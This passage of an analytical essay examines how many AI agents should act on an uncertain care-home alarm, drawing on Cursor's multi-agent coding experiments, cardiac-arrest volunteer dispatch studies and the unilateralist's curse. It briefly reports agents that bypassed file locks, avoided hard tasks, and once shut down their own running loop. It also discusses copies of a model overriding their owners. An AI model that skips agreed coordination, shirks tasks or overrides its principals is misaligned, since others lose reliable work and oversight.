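Carlini also saw an agent accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running. The claims in this project had no expiry date, as far as Carlini describes them. If that agent had claimed a task, its claim file would have kept the other agents off the task until somebody removed the file.

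Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the coding company Cursor had this problem with agents of equal status. The agents shared a file that showed who was doing what, and had to lock it before changing it. They held the lock too long, did not release it, or failed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it. Even when locking worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting did not help. It would be safer for ordinary software to grant and end leases, because a lease would then end even if the model failed to release it. A separate lease for each alarm would also avoid the queue for a single file.

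Cursor then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole. A lease wouldn't solve this problem, because it only frees tasks that an agent has claimed and then abandoned.

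Cursor did better when it gave the agents separate roles. In the design it eventually adopted, planners own the whole goal or a specific part of it and create tasks, while workers each complete one task and report back to the planner that assigned it. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the company's later system still separates planning from coding. The improvement fits the finding in *Aligning AI Teams* that one safety lead did better than eight equally responsible coders. Cursor's result is weaker evidence, because the company was also changing its models and instructions, and Lin doesn't report a controlled comparison. Newer models may also be better at handling locks.

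Even with clear roles, when Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor therefore let small errors stand for a while, and other agents soon fixed them. That was reasonable for a typing mistake in a program that nobody was using yet, but a care home could not leave an alarm unanswered on the assumption that someone else would soon respond.

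## How many helpers should act when success or need is uncertain?

If a backup agent waits for the first agent to fail, help may reach the resident too late. Two agents calling at once would be quicker, but one of the calls will often be unnecessary, and both will be if the alarm is false.

### When to send a second caller

Suppose each agent that tries to reach the nurse fails with probability f, independently of the others. A failed attempt still takes up the nurse's time, perhaps because she answers and can't hear anything. If m agents are already trying, one more makes a difference only if all m fail, which has probability f^m, and the extra one succeeds, which has probability 1 − f. With B for the value of help and K for the cost of a call, another agent is worth sending as long as

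B × f^m × (1 − f) > K

In the alarm example, B is 10 and K is 1. If f is 0.3, the first agent adds 7 units of expected benefit, the second adds 2.1 and the third adds 0.63, which is less than K. So two agents should call, which leaves a 9% chance that neither gets through.

| Chance that each agent fails | Best number to send at once | Chance that all of them fail | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
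| 10% | 1 | 10% | 8.0 |
| 30% | 2 | 9% | 7.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 13% | 5.8 |
| 70% | 4 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 90% | None | n/a | 0 |

The best number of agents rises as they become less reliable, but only up to a point. At a failure rate of 90%, even the first call is worth no more than the nurse's time it takes up. The best number also rises with the value of help. If help were worth 1,000 units and the failure rate were 30%, six agents should call at the same time.

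The agents could instead call one after another until one gets through. This takes 1/(1 − f) calls on average, or about 1.4, and all ten agents would fail only about six times in a million. If we ignore delay, the expected total is 8.6, compared with 7.1 for two calls at once.

Whether delay changes the answer depends on how much the resident loses while the agents find out if an attempt has worked. Call this loss D. Starting a second call immediately saves D if the first call fails, and wastes K if the first call succeeds. So calling in pairs is better than calling singly when

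f × D > (1 − f) × K

With f at 0.3, D has to be more than 2.3 units. If the agents learn the result of a call within 20 seconds, two calls at once are justified only if the resident is losing more than 7 units a minute. At the 1 unit a minute assumed earlier, the agents should take turns. If there is time for only one round of calls, the agents can't take turns and the first formula applies.

### Volunteers for cardiac arrests

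Emergency services face the same choice when they use a phone app to alert volunteers near someone whose heart has stopped. In *How should volunteers be dispatched to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest cases?*, Henderson, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) note that the patient has the best chance of survival if the service immediately alerts everyone nearby. They call this impractical because volunteers who get too many alerts, or who arrive to find a crowd, are thought to become less willing to respond. They instead seek to maximise survival while limiting the average number of alerts.

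*Simulation of phased alerting of community first responders for cardiac arrest* (van den Berg, Henderson and colleagues, 2026) used records of 29,307 alerts in New Zealand to compare ways of doing this. Volunteers accepted only 18% of the alerts. The table shows results for ten volunteers within a kilometre of each patient, with survivors counted nationwide.

| Who gets an alert | Alerts per patient | Survivors per year | Redundant arrivals per patient |
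|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| The closest volunteer | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| One at a time, with a replacement for anyone who declines | 1.3 | 123 | 0 |
| Six at once | 6 | 172 | 0.37 |
| Three every minute until someone accepts (New Zealand's policy) | 7 | 172 | 0.38 |
| All ten at once | 10 | 191 | 0.92 |

Asking volunteers one at a time did hardly any better than asking only one. The main reason seems to be unanswered alerts, not the time it takes to ask. Volunteers never saw 55% of the alerts, and the simulated system replaced a volunteer only after a refusal, so one unseen alert could stop the search. A time limit on each alert, like the one on a lease, would have let the system move on to the next volunteer.

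With 30 volunteers nearby, the best compromise was to alert seven and replace each one who declined. In the simulation, this gave 200 survivors a year, compared with 189 under New Zealand's policy, with fewer alerts and almost the same number of redundant arrivals. These gains are probably too large, because the simulation assumed that everyone who accepted an alert reached the patient, but in the records only about a third did.

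The simulation also assumed that an ambulance takes 13 minutes. In a randomised trial of 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests in and around Copenhagen, where ambulances took about seven minutes, alerting volunteers did not improve survival (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Among patients whom volunteers could reach in three to nine minutes, 13% were alive after 30 days if the service had alerted volunteers and 14% if it hadn't, which was not a significant difference. However, the share who received a defibrillator shock before the ambulance arrived rose from 6% to 14% with alerts.

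*Smartphone-activated volunteer responders and survival* (Gregers, Nehme and colleagues, 2025) found that patients in the Australian state of Victoria were 37% more likely to survive if a volunteer arrived before the ambulance. The study was observational, so the patients whom volunteers reached first may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The Danish trial is better evidence, at least for places with fast ambulances. Sending more helpers achieves little if professional help is about to arrive.

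The best number of helpers also depends on which part of the job still needs doing. *Association Between Number of Volunteer Responders and Interventions Before Ambulance Arrival* (2023) examined 906 cardiac arrests in Denmark. According to sciencenews.dk's *Volunteer responders improve the chances of bystander defibrillation*, patients had a 75% to 78% chance of receiving chest compressions from a bystander if no volunteer arrived early and a 95% chance if one did. More volunteers didn't raise that chance further, but they did raise the odds of a shock from a defibrillator. Those odds were about twice the baseline with one volunteer, three times with two and four times with three or more.

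Chest compressions resemble the call to the nurse because one person can start them immediately. A defibrillator is different because somebody has to find one and bring it. Of every five volunteers who accept, the Danish system therefore sends four to fetch a defibrillator and one straight to the patient. Its managers raised the number of alerts from 10 to 20 to make sure at least one person would accept, and on average six or seven now do.

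### When asking uses up a helper

A volunteer who gets an alert today may ignore the next one. Manshadi and Rodilitz studied this problem in *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing* (2020) with Food Rescue U.S., a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and restaurants to local agencies. About 22% of deliveries still have no driver on the day, so the charity messages some of its volunteers. Many of its local managers wait at least a week before messaging the same person again.

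Manshadi and Rodilitz used the charity's data from three places to simulate several ways of choosing which volunteers to message. They tested two simple rules, picking volunteers at random and picking those most likely to accept, with different numbers of messages per delivery. One message per delivery worked best for both rules in all three places.

This makes sense because every message uses up a chance to fill a later delivery. It would be surprising if each delivery stood alone, since one volunteer may well not accept. Suppose two volunteers would each accept half the time, and two deliveries need drivers this week. Messaging both volunteers about the first delivery fills it 75% of the time and leaves nobody to ask about the second. Messaging one volunteer about each delivery fills one delivery on average. In the formula for sending another helper, K therefore has to include the value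 of whatever else that helper could have done.

Manshadi and Rodilitz also designed a more elaborate policy, which decides for each volunteer whether to ask now or wait for a task that suits them better. It did much better than messaging people at random, and at least as well as messaging the volunteer most likely to help. The charity was reluctant to demand quick replies, so asking people in turn was not an option.

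AI agents don't get tired of alarms, and software can require them to answer within a second, so the care home has less reason to limit its requests. But the nurse they call can still tire. If two agents call about every alarm, the nurse may start ignoring the second call, so it will no longer be much of a backup.

### When the emergency may not be real

*Characterization of non-cardiac arrest PulsePoint activations in public and private settings* notes that about half of the cardiac arrests dispatchers suspect turn out to be other medical emergencies. *Automated and app-based activation of first responders for prehospital cardiac arrest* found that in Berlin, resuscitation took place in only 34.6% of cases where volunteers reached a patient. Many of these patients presumably still needed help, but a resident's alarm may go off because someone pressed the button by accident.

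If the chance that the emergency is real is r, the expected benefit of each extra call in the formula is multiplied by r. With f at 0.3, the first call is worth making if r is above 14%, and the second if r is above 48%.

The ten agents may also disagree about whether the emergency is real. Suppose each agent mistakes 5% of false alarms for emergencies, independently of the others, and calls the nurse whenever it sees an emergency. The chance that at least one agent calls about a given false alarm is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

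*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that arises when any one of several agents can take a step that would affect everyone, and each acts if it estimates that the step will do good. Even if all the agents care only about the common good and their errors are as likely to be low as high, the group acts too often, because the most favourable estimate determines whether the step is taken. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. A landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

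The risk that some agent takes a harmful step grows with the number of agents. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step does 1 unit of harm and the errors in the agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 unit. One agent alone would go ahead 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

One remedy is to require more than one agent to judge that there is an emergency before anyone calls. The next table shows the effect of this rule when the signs are so faint that each agent recognises a real emergency only half the time. It assumes that the home's system collects the agents' judgements and has one agent call.

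| Who has to see an emergency | Needless call when the alarm is false | No call when the emergency is real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 40% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 9% | 1% |
| At least three | 1% | 5% |
| More than half | Almost never | 62% |
| One agent chosen in advance | 5% | 50% |

A needless call loses 1 unit and a missed emergency loses 9. With those values, requiring two agents to agree is best if between 16% and 78% of alarms are real. If help were worth 1,000 units, one agent's judgement should be enough unless fewer than about 3% of alarms were real. The rule also has to allow for missing agents, because if only two of the ten are running and both must agree, they will miss 75% of these hard-to-recognise emergencies.

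Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position hold back often enough to cancel the group's bias. The agents can share their evidence, take a vote, or let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the last option with a rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so. This rule requires no discussion, but it doesn't protect against the tallest person's mistakes. In the alarm case, it would make needless calls much rarer but would ignore what the nine other agents had noticed.

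Agents on standby can therefore misread a designated agent's silence. Suppose the designated agent correctly finds that the alarm is false and doesn't call. If the other nine see only that nobody has called, any of them that wrongly sees an emergency will step in, and the chance of a needless call goes back up to 37%. A separate record of which agents have investigated and found no emergency helps here too, because the others can then step in if the designated agent has neither called nor recorded a "no", and can weigh a recorded "no" against their own evidence.

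An agent can also correct for the curse without communicating, by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, a step is as likely to do good as harm, and the agents' estimates of its value are noisy. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw that affects collective action by every kind of agent.

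Critics question how much harm unilateral action has done. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may have been too timid for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of action.

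That reply matters for rescues, since potential helpers often hold back because others are present. Ten agents that each tend to leave the call to somebody else are already biased towards inaction, and telling them to be more cautious would make this worse. The case for requiring agreement is stronger when a mistake would do serious damage, such as when an agent could have the fire brigade break down a resident's door.

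### Copies that make the same mistake

All these figures assume that the agents' errors are independent. If the ten agents are copies of one model reading the same record, they may all make the same mistake. The table compares independent agents with copies that always reach the same judgement, keeping each agent's accuracy as before.

| | Independent agents | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one sees an emergency in a false alarm** | 40% | 5% |
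| **At least two do** | 9% | 5% |
| **All ten do** | Almost never | 5% |
| **Nobody recognises a real emergency** | 0.1% | 50% |

Copies of one agent are less prone to the unilateralist's curse than independent agents, because they all make the same judgment. But when they are wrong, all ten may call, so the average number of needless calls is the same as with ten independent agents. Requiring two copies to agree doesn't prevent these calls, since the second always agrees with the first. The bigger disadvantage is that ten copies miss as many real emergencies as one would.

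Most groups will fall somewhere in between. If n equally accurate agents give estimates with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two. Begin and colleagues found a figure of 1.4 for copies of a small model, which is what ten agents would be worth with a correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand agents would be worth less than 1.5.

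Shared errors also weaken the case for sending two callers at once. With a failure rate of 0.3, the second caller is worth sending only if it would succeed at least a third of the time when the first had failed. A copy that dials the same wrong number won't meet that standard, but an agent with a different model and another way of reaching the nurse might. Similarly, a motion sensor in the resident's room would do more than an eleventh copy to help the care home judge whether an alarm is real.

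### Guidance that all copies share

Copies of a model also share any guidance its developer has published on how it should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, covers its general-access Claude models. Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and uses it in training, but acknowledges that the models might not always behave as it describes. If training had left Claude too quick or too slow to act on doubtful alarms, ten copies in the care home would probably share the fault.

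*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* observes that many instances of a model each receive one narrow subtask without knowing how it fits into the whole. A model therefore has much less context than a human employee, and its behaviour is not the only way to achieve safety, or necessarily the main one. In the care home, an agent that sees a single alarm can't tell that the same button has gone off by mistake six times this week. The home's own system can, so it is a better place to set how many agents must agree.

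OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Copying makes that concern more pressing, since a mistaken view of when to override an owner could lead a great many agents to override their owners at once. Under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest guide to what people value, within limits set by the company and subject to human oversight. An owner who told an agent to get a second opinion before acting on a doubtful alarm could therefore expect it to comply in most cases.
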